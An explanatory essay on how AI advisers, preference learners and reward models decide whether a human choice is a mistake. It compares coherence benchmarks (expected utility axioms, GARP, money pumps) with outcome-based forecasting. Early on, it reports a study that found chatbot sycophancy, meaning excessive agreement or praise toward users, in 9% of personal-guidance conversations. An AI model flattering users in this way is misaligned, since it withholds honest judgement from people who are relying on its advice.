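# Coherence and outcome benchmarks for AI systems that evaluate human choices

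## What it means for an AI system to call a human choice a mistake

An AI system calls a human choice a mistake when it treats the choice as an error, whether it tells the person so or only gives the choice less weight when learning. To do this it needs a standard of error, and the two competing standards are the coherence benchmark and the outcome benchmark. Under the coherence benchmark, a choice is mistaken when, taken together with the person's other choices, it breaks a rule of consistency. Economists call these rules axioms. Under one such axiom, anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should prefer tea to juice. Under the outcome benchmark, a choice is mistaken when an available alternative has a better predicted result on a named measure, such as savings at retirement or years of life. Because consistent choices can turn out badly and inconsistent ones can turn out well,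 the benchmark affects whose choices the system treats as mistakes.

### Three kinds of system

An AI adviser comments on or recommends choices, but the user still makes them. Chatbots now do this often. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a random sample of 1 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000 conversations. In roughly 6% of those, or about 38,000, people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or move across the country. Personal finance accounted for 11% of these guidance conversations, a little over 4,000.

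An AI adviser's replies show what it counts as a mistake, and the user can dispute them. Anthropic gives examples of verdicts it does not want from Claude, such as telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". If quitting is in fact a mistake, that reply is a missed error. The opposite failure is a false flag, which means calling a choice a mistake when it isn't one. Anthropic's researchers used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, and found it in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. The classifier looked for willingness to push back and speak frankly but did not check whether the pushback was right, so an AI system with a low sycophancy rate can still raise many false flags. Anthropic says that what makes guidance good, and how to measure it, are open questions.

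A preference learner infers what a person wants from their choices or statements, to predict what they will do or to act for them. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a study of whether personal AI agents stay loyal to their users, describes people who connect their email, financial accounts and purchase histories to an agent and then delegate decisions to it, from booking travel to choosing insurance. The shopping agent in *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) receives the user's history and price limit, along with an instruction to complete the purchase and not to interrupt the user unless truly necessary. Suppose the history shows that the user paid for express delivery on gifts ordered a month early. The agent can treat this as a preference for speed and pay for express delivery again, or treat it as a mistake and not pay for it. Either way, the agent has applied a standard for what counts as a mistake,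 and the user may never see that standard.

Designers usually build in that standard by assuming that human choices are noisy. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) explains that because people can make mistakes, researchers typically model them as "noisily rational", meaning more likely, but not certain, to pick the option they value more. These models then treat a choice that does not fit the inferred values as a mistake. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) describes a common version for gambles, which uses a textbook theory of rational choice for the systematic part of behavior and a random error term for the rest.

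How much an AI system can learn about a person's preferences from their choices depends heavily on what its designer assumes about how the person chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If the designer assumes only that the person's choices come close to the best ones over time, the system can learn the person's favorite action in each situation from a record of those choices but, in general, nothing about how the person ranks the other actions. Guarantees about the whole ranking are possible from the same sort of record if the designer instead assumes a particular pattern of noise in the choices. According to the paper, however, the standard noise pattern does not capture the limits of human reasoning.

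A reward model learns from human comparisons to score outputs, and developers use these scores to train another model. Typically an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that these marks are judgements made under instructions and time pressure, not ground truth as labels in a mathematical dataset are. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Standard training still fits one scale of scores to all the marks and treats whatever does not fit as uniform noise. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) judge error more selectively by having a language model estimate how likely each human comparison is to reflect a cognitive bias and giving the suspect ones less weight in training. They assume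 that people hold true preferences which bias can obscure, a substantial assumption that economists have argued over for years.

### Preference, utility and paternalism

In economics, a preference is a ranking of one thing above another, and it is separate from beliefs about those things. *Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018) gives the example of a man who picks a sour apple over a pear because he thinks the apple is sweet. Some philosophers would say that he has shown a preference for the sour apple, but an economist would say that he prefers sweet apples to pears and holds a false belief about this one. The only data for a system that learns from his choice is that he took the apple.

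Utility is a number that represents how much a person values a result. It need not rise in step with money, since a second $1,000 may matter less to someone than the first. The expected utility of a gamble weights the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of result $x_i$ and $u(x_i)$ is its utility. Take a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. If $100 has a utility of 10 for someone and nothing has a utility of 0, the toss has an expected utility of 5. Should $40 in hand have a utility of 6 for the same person, expected utility theory recommends the $40, even though the toss pays $50 on average. Caution about money is not in itself an error under this theory.

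Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes means paternalism, which interferes with how people pursue their own goals, from ends paternalism, which replaces those goals. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020) gives the GPS device as an example of means paternalism, because the driver chooses the destination and the device helps with the route. Sending the driver to the gym when the driver had asked for the beach would be ends paternalism.

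### Where the two standards come from

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond drew the distinction behind the two benchmarks to make sense of a division in the study of human judgement. *Introduction to the special issue* (Dunwoody, 2009) quotes his 1996 account. Coherence researchers ask whether a person's judgements are consistent with each other, regardless of accuracy, while correspondence researchers ask whether the judgements match the facts, regardless of whether anyone can justify the reasoning. Someone in the Sahara who gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain is consistent but badly wrong. A doctor who puts a patient's chance of recovery at 70% and the chance of no recovery at 35% is inconsistent, because the two add up to 105%, though each figure may be within a few points of the truth.

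Hammond thought that one group of psychologists kept finding people irrational while another found them well adapted to their surroundings because the two groups judged people by different criteria. According to FABBS's *Kenneth Hammond, PhD*, he favored a middle approach that drew on both, particularly in matters of policy.

Hammond's terms, "coherence" and "correspondence", have drawn criticism. Dunwoody accepts the distinction but thinks it incomplete, because it doesn't separate consistency with one's own other judgments from conformity to a norm that other people accept, and it leaves out what the person is trying to achieve. Polonioli (2015) is harsher, arguing in *The uses and abuses of the coherence* that later researchers stretched both terms. They extended "correspondence" from accuracy to speed, economy of effort and even evolutionary fitness, and "coherence" to a willingness to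 trade one attribute off against another, which has little to do with consistency. Polonioli recommends dropping both words and asking instead whether behavior follows the relevant rules or achieves the relevant goals.

Polonioli reviews a difficulty raised by several researchers, who hold that correspondence applies only to beliefs because a preference cannot be accurate or inaccurate. This matters for AI systems because much of what an adviser or a preference learner flags is a choice, and no fact about the world makes a choice of apples over pears true. Results can still count against a choice, but only relative to some goal, so someone has to pick the outcome benchmark's measure and state it.

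Economics gives a reason to leave most choices alone. Its traditional method, revealed preference, infers what is good for people from what they choose. The economist B. Douglas Bernheim set out the premises in 2016: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, stable and coherent preferences govern our judgements, and those preferences guide our choices. Behavioral research has weakened the premise of stable preferences in particular, since people choose differently when the same options come in a different order or at a different hour. Behavioral welfare economics still respects people's choices, except those it classes as errors, so its conclusions depend heavily on how it identifies errors.

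Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information available, and would have chosen another available option without that misunderstanding. He points out that the more obvious definition, a choice that goes against the person's true preferences, is circular because analysts infer those preferences from choices that were not mistakes. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas. It holds pears, and the red box holds apples. Her choice was a mistake if she would switch to the red box after looking inside both. If she likes pears better than apples, she chose correctly despite her confusion.

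Inconsistency alone does not meet these conditions. When someone with no evident confusion accepts $3 for an object in one setting and insists on $5 in another, Bernheim concludes only that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to that person, without picking either answer as the true one. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* describes a common practice among other economists of treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes, then reconstructing the preferences people would have acted on had they reasoned correctly. The paper objects that this pictures people as rational agents trapped inside psychological shells. The objection seems to apply to reward models too, because Horter and colleagues are also looking for the preferences a person would express without bias.

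A third test is whether the person calls the choice a mistake after being shown the conflict or the forecast and given the freedom to revise the choice. Bernheim's definition comes close to this test. The person's judgment can agree with either benchmark or with neither.

### One user, four gambles

Suppose a user answers two questions about money, choosing between A and B in the first and between C and D in the second. Each gamble pays nothing if it fails.

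| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning | The user's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3,000 | 100% | Chosen over B |
| B | $4,000 | 80% | |
| C | $3,000 | 25% | |
| D | $4,000 | 20% | Chosen over C |

The questions come from a 1979 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The user is not unusual, since most people in that study took the guaranteed $3,000. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri and Alí, 2020) reports a repetition of the study with adjusted sums. The repetition covered more than 4,000 people in 19 countries and found the same tendencies on 16 of 17 questions, according to IPS News' *the science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020).

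All three kinds of system could encounter this user. The user might give an adviser both answers in a chat and ask for comment. A preference learner might find them in the user's history just before it has to choose an insurance policy, and would have to decide how much weight to give each. For a reward model, the user might be an annotator who prefers the reply recommending A in one conversation and the reply recommending D in another. The coherence and outcome benchmarks disagree about this user, so a designer has to choose between them to settle what any of these systems should do.

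### Error, confidence and permission

People tend to confuse three questions: whether a choice is a mistake, how sure the system can be that it is, and what the system may do about it. This is because all three are easy to answer in the most vivid cases. Bernheim's favorite example is an American visitor to London who looks left and steps in front of a bus coming from the right. The visitor has plainly made a mistake, any bystander can see it, and hardly anyone would object to someone pulling the visitor back.

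Most choices are harder to judge from the outside. Sunstein describes a car buyer, Sarah Masters, who turns down a $75 safety package that includes a rear-view camera. She has plausibly made a mistake, perhaps because she did not know what the camera does or was too optimistic about her own driving. But she may have understood both and had better uses for $75. A system that has only the refusal to go on cannot tell which explanation is right, however good its definition of error. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argued that society judges individuals using general presumptions, which may be wrong, or right in general but wrong for a particular person.

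Automated flags have the same weakness. Horter and colleagues found that their language-model judge detected some biases better than others, and they used 20 labeled examples of each bias to correct cases where its scores were systematically in the wrong direction. They needed to correct how the system recognized bias, but their definition of bias stayed the same.

Even certainty that a choice is a mistake does not settle what a system may do about it. Mill held that a person's own good is never sufficient reason to compel them. Sunstein thinks regulators should presume in favor of choices that are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias, but may set that presumption aside when a choice makes someone's life go badly enough. Bernheim sees no objective basis for overruling people about what they want for its own sake. Sunstein replies that few real choices are about such wants, since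 even a liking for apples is mostly a means to something else, and that what people want for its own sake can also serve them poorly. Bernheim and Sunstein could agree on every fact about Sarah Masters and still disagree about whether to make the camera compulsory.

An AI system can respond to a human choice in many ways, most of them far milder than compulsion. An adviser can ask a question or mention a forecast, and the user can ignore both. *Preference Is Not Permission* describes a shopping agent whose permission to act depends on evidence. A second, cheaper model reads the shopper's main concern and the product information. Unless that information gives positive evidence that the product resolves the concern, the agent may at most ask the user to confirm. This check works without anyone deciding that the purchase would be a mistake. Reward model training usually has no equivalent step.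 When it discounts an annotator's comparison, the annotator isn't told and can't explain the choice.

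## The coherence benchmark: error as the breaking of a consistency rule

The user who chose A and D in the four gambles broke the independence axiom, though neither choice breaks it alone. Taking a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 is ordinary caution, and preferring a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000 is not odd either.

### Transitivity and independence

Transitivity is the rule behind the earlier example of tea, coffee and juice. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), a machine-checked treatment of expected utility theory, states it for any three options: if someone ranks p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, then they rank p at least as high as r. Cyclic preferences break this rule, and they can arise from tastes that seem reasonable. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), a philosopher's defense of the axioms, describes a coffee drinker who can't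 taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so prefers the smaller amount in each pair. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three.

Independence applies to gambles. If someone prefers one gamble to another, the preference should survive when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. With p as any probability above zero and Z as the third gamble:

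$$A \succ B \;\Rightarrow\; pA + (1-p)Z \;\succ\; pB + (1-p)Z$$

In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson motivates the rule with a coin toss that decides whether the winner travels to Freedonia or Sylvania. Adding travel money to the Freedonia trip should make the whole prospect more attractive, because the Sylvania trip is unchanged.

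Expected utility theory needs two more axioms. Completeness requires that a person can rank any two options, with ties allowed. Continuity rules out results so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of them outweighs everything else. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences obey all four axioms chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. *From Axioms to Algorithms* notes that independence is often the most controversial of the four.

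The four gambles test independence because C is a 25% chance of getting A, and D is a 25% chance of getting B (a quarter of 80% is 20%). The second question is the first one placed behind a one-in-four draw. Setting the utility of winning nothing at zero, the user's two choices require:

$$\text{A over B:}\quad u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000)$$

$$\text{D over C:}\quad 0.2\,u(4000) > 0.25\,u(3000), \;\text{ so }\; 0.8\,u(4000) > u(3000)$$

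The correct choice in both questions depends on whether u(3,000) exceeds 0.8 u(4,000), and the user's choices imply that it does in one question but not in the other. No degree of caution about money can explain both choices, since a cautious enough person would take A and C and a bolder one would take B and D.

The user has not broken transitivity, however, because the choices fit the ranking A, B, D, C, from best to worst. A system that checked only for cycles in preferences would find no error, so a designer who adopts the coherence benchmark still has to decide which axioms to include.

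### Two ways to repair the same conflict

Independence requires the user to change at least one choice but does not specify which one. If the user plays one gamble from each pair, the possible combinations compare as follows.

| Choices | Obeys independence? | Total expected money |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | Yes | $3,750 |
| A and D (the user's) | No | $3,800 |
| B and C | No | $3,950 |
| B and D | Yes | $4,000 |

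Switching from D to C makes the user consistent but lowers the expected total by $50. Switching from A to B also makes the user consistent, and raises the expected total by $200. The combination with the lowest expected total, A and C, is consistent. B and C breaks independence in the opposite direction from the user's original choices, yet its expected total is $200 higher than that of A and C.

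Expected money doesn't determine which choice to change either. With A, the user is certain to get at least $3,000. With B and D, the user has a 16% chance of getting nothing, assuming the two gambles are independent. A user who needs $3,000 for rent has a good reason to keep A, and might reasonably switch from D to C if consistency matters to them. Someone who took A only because the word "certain" was reassuring might prefer to switch to B. An AI adviser can justifiably tell the user that the choices conflict, but it needs information beyond the axiom to advise which one to change.

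### Consistency in purchases

Shopping records seldom contain gambles with stated odds, so economists use a different test for them, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. It starts from the idea that someone who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable likes the first at least as much. Let $p^i$ be the prices at purchase $i$ and $x^i$ the basket bought. The person has directly revealed a preference for $x^i$ over $x^j$ if

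$$p^i \cdot x^i \;\ge\; p^i \cdot x^j$$

so that the basket they bought cost at least as much as the one they passed over. Several such comparisons can form a chain. GARP requires that if a chain leads from $x^i$ down to $x^j$, the person never bought $x^j$ at prices where $x^i$ would have cost strictly less. A theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967 shows that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced all of them.

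Suppose a shopper has 10 to spend on each of two days. On Monday apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday the prices swap, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Each basket costs 10 on the day it is bought but would have cost only 8 on the other day. The shopper has therefore revealed a strict preference for each basket over the other, and no utility function that increases with the amount of fruit is consistent with both choices.

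Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, measures how serious such conflicts are. It multiplies every budget by the same fraction $e$, and counts a preference as revealed only if

$$e\,(p^i \cdot x^i) \;\ge\; p^i \cdot x^j$$

The score is the largest $e$ at which the purchases satisfy GARP. At 0.9, the shopper's budget on each day is 9 and the other basket costs 8, so the conflict remains. At 0.8, the budget is 8, exactly the cost of the other basket, and GARP allows this tie. The shopper's CCEI is therefore 0.8. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, give a shortcut for a conflict between two purchases. For each purchase, the cost of the rejected basket is divided by the amount spent, and the CCEI is the larger ratio. Here both ratios are 8/10. A CCEI of 0.8 is usually taken to mean that the shopper wastes at most 20% of the budget through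 inconsistency.

If prices kept alternating, a dealer could profit from this waste by buying each basket on the day it cost 8 and selling it to the shopper on the day it cost 10, making 4 on the pair. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) treats purchases that allow this sort of profit as containing a money pump, and examines how that test relates to utility maximization. Purchases can contain a money pump and still satisfy GARP. Suppose the shopper has only 5 to spend on Tuesday and buys 2 apples and 1 pear. Monday's basket, at 8, is now unaffordable, so the purchases satisfy GARP. Yet a dealer could buy Tuesday's basket for 4 and sell it for 5, and buy Monday's basket for 8 and sell it for 10, for a total profit of 3. Being poorer on Tuesday is hardly a mistake, so a profitable trade against someone's purchases does not by itself prove that they are inconsistent.

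### What the benchmark gets by without

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2010), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used the CCEI to measure the quality of decisions among 1,182 Dutch adults. Each person divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, and a computer redrew the prices each time. Participants knew that one account, picked with equal chance, would pay out. Their scores averaged 0.881, compared with 0.659 for simulated people who chose at random, so the test could distinguish purposeful choices from random ones.

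The best argument for the coherence benchmark is the reason Choi and colleagues give for preferring consistency to other measures. An outsider usually can't tell whether a household that has saved little planned badly, cares less about the future, or knows something about its prospects that the outsider doesn't. Any consistent ranking passes a consistency test, even an impatient or reckless one, and their task needed no special knowledge. A system applying the benchmark therefore doesn't have to forecast anyone's retirement or decide how much people should save. This is a considerable advantage for an AI adviser with millions of users who want different things. The benchmark also seems to avoid ends paternalism, because the system judges people's choices only against their other choices.

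A consistency score needs a cut-off, and the theory does not provide one. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95, which Choi and colleagues call purely subjective; 45.2% of their subjects scored above it, though only 22.8% had no violations. Ordinary purchases also rarely test consistency, because prices and incomes tend to move in ways that leave few opportunities for a contradiction. The experiment used such varied budgets for this reason. A year of purchases without conflicts therefore gives a preference learner little evidence about whether the shopper is consistent.

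### A perfect score for a bad choice

People who are consistently wrong also pass the benchmark. In the two-account experiment, a person might always put everything in account 1. With a budget of 10 and prices of 1 and 2, they buy 10 tokens in account 1 and none in account 2, or (10, 0). When the prices swap, they buy (5, 0). A utility function that counts only the tokens in account 1 explains both purchases, so the CCEI is a perfect 1.

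But at the second set of prices, (0, 10) was also available. Since each account is equally likely to pay, the person chose a 50% chance of 5 tokens over a 50% chance of 10, which is the worse choice whatever their attitude to risk. Of the 1,182 people in the experiment, 29 did something close to this, choosing the same end of the budget line almost every time.

Choi and colleagues catch such cases by adding a mirror image of every purchase, with the accounts and their prices swapped, and recomputing the score. The mirror image of (5, 0) is (0, 5), bought when account 1 is cheaper. In the combined record, the person spends 10 on (5, 0) when (0, 5) costs 5, and 10 on (0, 5) when (5, 0) costs 5. The score falls from 1 to 0.5. Across all subjects, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

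The mirror test works because it adds a premise that GARP lacks, that people should care how much they are paid and not which account pays them. This premise is hard to dispute in this experiment. But if account 1 were a sister's business and account 2 a stranger's, a person could reasonably care which one paid, and the system would need to know about that relationship.

A high CCEI doesn't show that someone obeys independence either. Echenique and colleagues reanalyzed three experiments with more than 1,000 subjects each and found that people with high scores varied widely in how closely they followed expected utility theory. The CCEI removes conflicts by shrinking budgets, but expected utility theory restricts the rate at which a person will trade money in one event for money in another. Changing the size of a budget doesn't correct a mistake about that rate.

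### The money-pump argument

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is that someone who breaks them would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free. For example, someone holding a cup of tea might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. A trader offers them juice for the tea, then coffee for the juice, then the original tea for the coffee plus ten cents. They like every swap but end up with the same tea and ten cents less.

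This version fails against a drinker who knows the whole series of offers in advance and reasons backward. Gustafsson requires the drinker to have this knowledge, because losing to a better-informed trader need not be irrational. The drinker would accept the final swap, so taking the coffee means ending up with tea minus ten cents. They would rather have juice, so they stop at the juice and pay nothing.

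Gustafsson's improved version puts the payment at the start. The trader asks for ten cents to go away. If the drinker refuses, the trader will offer to swap the tea for coffee, and if the drinker refuses that too, for juice. The drinker knows that they would accept the juice, so turning down the coffee means getting juice. They prefer coffee to juice, so they would take the coffee. Refusing to pay therefore means ending up with coffee, and they prefer tea minus ten cents to coffee. So they pay, although they could have kept the tea and the ten cents by refusing three times.

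A similar scheme works on the user with the four gambles. Suppose the user holds D as a two-stage ticket, which has a 25% chance of turning into B and is otherwise worthless. The trader asks for $1 to go away. If the user refuses and the ticket turns into B, the trader will offer to swap it for A. The user prefers A to B and would accept, so refusing to pay turns D into C. The user prefers D to C, and we can assume the difference is worth more than $1 to them, so they pay to avoid an offer that they would have been glad to accept.

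Concluding from these stories that the preferences are irrational requires several premises, most of which critics have disputed.

The classic money pump assumes that anyone who prefers tea to coffee would pay at least a tiny amount to get tea instead. That is plausible for strict preferences, but transitivity also covers ties. Someone might be indifferent between tea and coffee and between coffee and juice, yet prefer tea to juice. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump does not work on this person, who has no cycle of strict preferences to exploit. Gustafsson responds by building three lotteries that rotate the same drinks across three possible events, so that each lottery is at least as good as the next in every event and better in one. The person should then prefer each lottery to the next, and the last to the first, which gives the trader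 a cycle to exploit. This step requires completeness and an extra principle for comparing lotteries event by event.

Completeness is harder to defend with a money pump. Someone who can't rank an apple against an orange may still be unable to rank them when the apple is slightly smaller. They might swap the apple for the orange and then the orange for the smaller apple. But nothing compels them to make the second swap, so Gustafsson needs further principles about caution to rule these preferences out. In *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 essay against the claim that advanced AI agents will satisfy the axioms, Elliott Thornley argues that the money pump for completeness depends on an assumption that is probably false. He also distinguishes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which shows what follows if someone obeys the axioms, from the claim that people ought to obey them. That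 claim rests on money-pump arguments, which carry substantive assumptions and are not theorems.

The argument also relies on the drinker predicting their own later choices. One objection is that the prediction concerns what they would do after refusing to pay, which the argument itself calls irrational, and someone who has just acted irrationally may have no reason to trust themselves to act rationally next. Putting the payment first largely answers this objection. If refusing were rational, the drinker would have made no error yet, so they could trust their next choice and predict that they would end up with coffee. But they prefer tea minus ten cents to coffee, so refusing is irrational after all.

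A more serious dispute is whether past plans should count. The pump assumes that only the options still ahead matter at each step. The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected this in 1990 with his theory of resolute choice, under which a person picks the best overall plan and sticks to it. A resolute drinker plans to refuse all three offers, does so, and keeps the tea. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) uses the same idea to defend people who break independence. It cites the economist Peter Hammond's 1988 result that a person must obey independence if they always follow through on their plans and consider only what is still possible at each step. Someone who gives up the second condition can still follow through on their plans, and can break independence without being pumped. The essay compares this to keeping a commitment that has become burdensome.

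Gustafsson replies that when the last offer comes, the resolute drinker still prefers juice to tea. If they refuse the offer anyway, they choose against their preference. If the plan has changed what they prefer, they escape only by giving up the cycle of preferences, and so concede that something was wrong with it. I find this persuasive as a criticism of the drinker's preferences, but less so as a criticism of their conduct.

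A person who actually refuses all three offers loses nothing, and a system that had data only on the refusals would find no mistake.

### How the options are described

Describing the results more finely can also remove the conflict. A drinker might say that tea minus ten cents is worse "when I could have kept it for free", and decline to pay for that reason. The same approach works for the user with the four gambles. Suppose $4,000 has a utility of 100 and $3,000 a utility of 78, and winning nothing is worth 0 in the second question. In the first question, winning nothing also means having turned down a certain $3,000, and suppose the regret makes it worth −20. Then B is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76, less than A's 78, while D is worth 20 and C 19.5. The user's choices of A and D now both maximize expected utility.

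If every such redescription were acceptable, no pattern of choices could break an axiom. Gustafsson therefore allows two results to count as different only if a rational person may care about the difference. In one example, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This looks like a cycle, but staying at home might be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, and it isn't when the alternative is Rome. Gustafsson accepts cowardice as something a person may care about, but not a wish to avoid being money-pumped for its own sake, since by the time that wish matters, the chance of keeping the tea for free has gone.

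This restriction weakens the main argument for the coherence benchmark. To decide whether the person is inconsistent, a system has to decide whether cowardice or regret is a legitimate thing to care about. That is a narrower view about what matters in someone's life than the outcome benchmark requires, but the system still needs it. The problem is severe for a preference learner, because the labels in its data ("home", "Rome", "$0") fix how the options are described before anyone has asked the person.

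### Rare traders and endless offers

Hardly anyone meets a trader who knows their preferences and has a suitable series of offers ready. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant to the money-pump argument, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which situations they happen to meet. He says explicitly that the argument doesn't aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. An AI adviser that warned a user of losses because of a money pump would be claiming more than the argument supports, since whether inconsistent people lose anything in practice is an empirical question.

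Critics also object that money-pump arguments would make even reasonable preferences count as irrational. In one example, a trader keeps offering a little more money, without end, but takes it all back and charges a fee if the person never stops accepting. Someone who prefers more money to less seems bound to accept every offer and pay the fee. Gustafsson answers that a person who looks ahead can see that accepting every offer leads to a loss, so they can't be rationally required to do it. They may have to stop at an arbitrary point and miss out on some money, but that is different from paying for what was already theirs.

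### Small worlds

All of these arguments depend on people knowing what they are choosing between. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, argues that the axioms do not set the standard for rational choice where this condition fails. He takes the point from Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, who developed his axioms for what he called small worlds. In a small world, a person can list every possible state of affairs and every consequence of each action. Savage thought it "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play chess in this way.

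The two examples fail for different reasons. Nobody can list everything that might happen at a picnic. The rules of chess are fully known, but the game has about 10<sup>120</sup> possible sequences of moves, too many for any person or machine to examine. Gigerenzer applies the same reasoning to the axioms themselves. Ranking the 10 websites that existed in 1992 would have taken 45 comparisons. By 2016 there were over a billion websites, and ranking them would have taken around 10<sup>18</sup> comparisons. If people can't check whether their preferences are complete, they can't check whether they are transitive, and Gigerenzer holds that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. He recommends judging people's rules of thumb by how well they work in a given environment.

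The objection does not apply to the user with the four gambles, because all the prizes and probabilities are stated. The difficulty of checking everything also does not excuse every conflict. Nobody can rank a billion websites, but if a person compares three and prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, the conflict is easy to see.

The best reply to Gigerenzer uses a case in which people don't know the probabilities, one of the things he says they need to know. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider two urns of red and black balls. Half the balls in the first urn are red, but the proportion in the second is unknown. Many people would rather have a ticket that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the first urn is red than the same ticket for the second urn, and they have the same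 preference when the tickets are for black. They are ambiguity-averse, meaning they avoid bets whose odds they don't know.

Now suppose such a person learns whether the two draws match in color. If the colors match, a ticket on red from the first urn pays exactly when a ticket on red from the second does, so the person has no reason to prefer either. If the colors differ, red from the second urn pays exactly when black from the first does, so the person keeps their original preference between the red tickets only if they now prefer red to black in the first urn. By the same reasoning, they keep their preference between the black tickets only if they now prefer black to red. They can't do both, so for at least one color they know in advance that their preference will disappear or reverse whatever they learn. A trader can exploit this by attaching a small penalty to the ticket they favor now.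 They would swap that ticket for the other once they learned whether the colors matched, and they will pay a further small sum at the outset to avoid learning this and being offered the swap.

This argument never uses a probability for the second urn, so it extends the money pump beyond gambles with known odds. It still assumes that the person knows what offers are coming and what each ticket pays in every possible case. Elga and Gustafsson also exclude people who consider ambiguity only to break ties, since those people wouldn't pay to avoid it. The argument considerably weakens Gigerenzer's point about unknown odds, but his point about unlisted possibilities, the picnic problem, still holds.

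Most choices people bring to an AI adviser are more like the picnic than the urns. Suppose a user leaves a secure job for a start-up and, in the same week, pays for an extended warranty on a laptop. To find a conflict between these choices, a system has to turn each into a gamble by listing the possible results and, for expected utility, assigning them probabilities. The user may know that the old employer is about to close, or that the laptop holds the only copy of the start-up's work. If the system's list omits such facts, it may flag an inconsistency that comes from the list rather than from the user's choices.

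## The outcome benchmark: error as a worse predicted result

Under the outcome benchmark, a system would judge the start-up job and the laptop warranty separately, without needing to find a conflict between them. For the job, it would forecast how the user would likely fare if they left and if they stayed, and flag the choice to leave if staying looked clearly better.

Suppose a person chooses $a$ when another option $b$ is available. Let $M$ be the measure, scaled so that more is better, and $T$ the horizon, meaning the date at which the measure applies. Let $I$ be the information available at the time of the choice, and $\delta$ a margin of zero or more. The system flags $a$ if, for some available $b$,

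$$E[M_T(b) \mid I] \;-\; E[M_T(a) \mid I] \;>\; \delta$$

Here $E$ is the probability-weighted average, as in expected utility. If the user can expect savings of $310,000 at age 60 by staying and $290,000 by leaving, a system with a margin of $10,000 flags the decision to leave.

The information $I$ could be the chooser's or the system's. Suppose the chooser turns down a pension plan without knowing that the employer would match every contribution. A system that knows about the match has a good reason to mention it, but the chooser hasn't reasoned badly. A system that gives advice should therefore use the best information that it or the chooser has, while a system that rates past choices should use only what the chooser could have known.

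### Bad luck is not error

The definition compares predicted results, not realized ones. Someone who chooses B over A in the four gambles has an 80% chance of getting $4,000 and a 20% chance of getting nothing. If we scored the decision by its realized result, it would be a $1,000 success if they got the $4,000 and a $3,000 mistake if they got nothing.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decisions, including those of language models, objects to scoring choices by their results because the decision maker doesn't control how the uncertainty resolves. The paper accepts results as a measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, such as that the person has suitable incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

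People often ignore this distinction when they judge others. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a repeat of a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey. Participants read about a physician who went ahead with a heart operation and rated the decision from −3 (a very bad decision) to 3 (an excellent one). In one version the operation killed 8% of patients but this patient lived, while in the other it killed 2% but this patient died. The riskier decision got an average rating of 1.66 and the safer one 0.88. Ratings given after the result is known can therefore mislead a system that treats them as judgments of the decision itself.

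Realized results still matter, because forecasts come from them. A single death is weak evidence of whether the surgeon should have operated, but the 2% risk estimate comes from the death rate over thousands of similar operations.

### What the system must fix first

The system needs a measure of outcomes before it can forecast anything. The old job might lead to more savings at 60 and the start-up to more day-to-day satisfaction, but the system can't determine from data about savings and satisfaction which of the two the user ought to care about.

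Even when everyone agrees on the measure, the time horizon can change whether a choice counts as an error. Suppose the old job pays $80,000 a year, while the start-up pays $60,000 for three years and $100,000 after that. By leaving, the user would earn $60,000 less in total over three years, the same over six, and $80,000 more over ten. A system that compares earnings over three years would therefore flag the move, but not if it compared them over ten.

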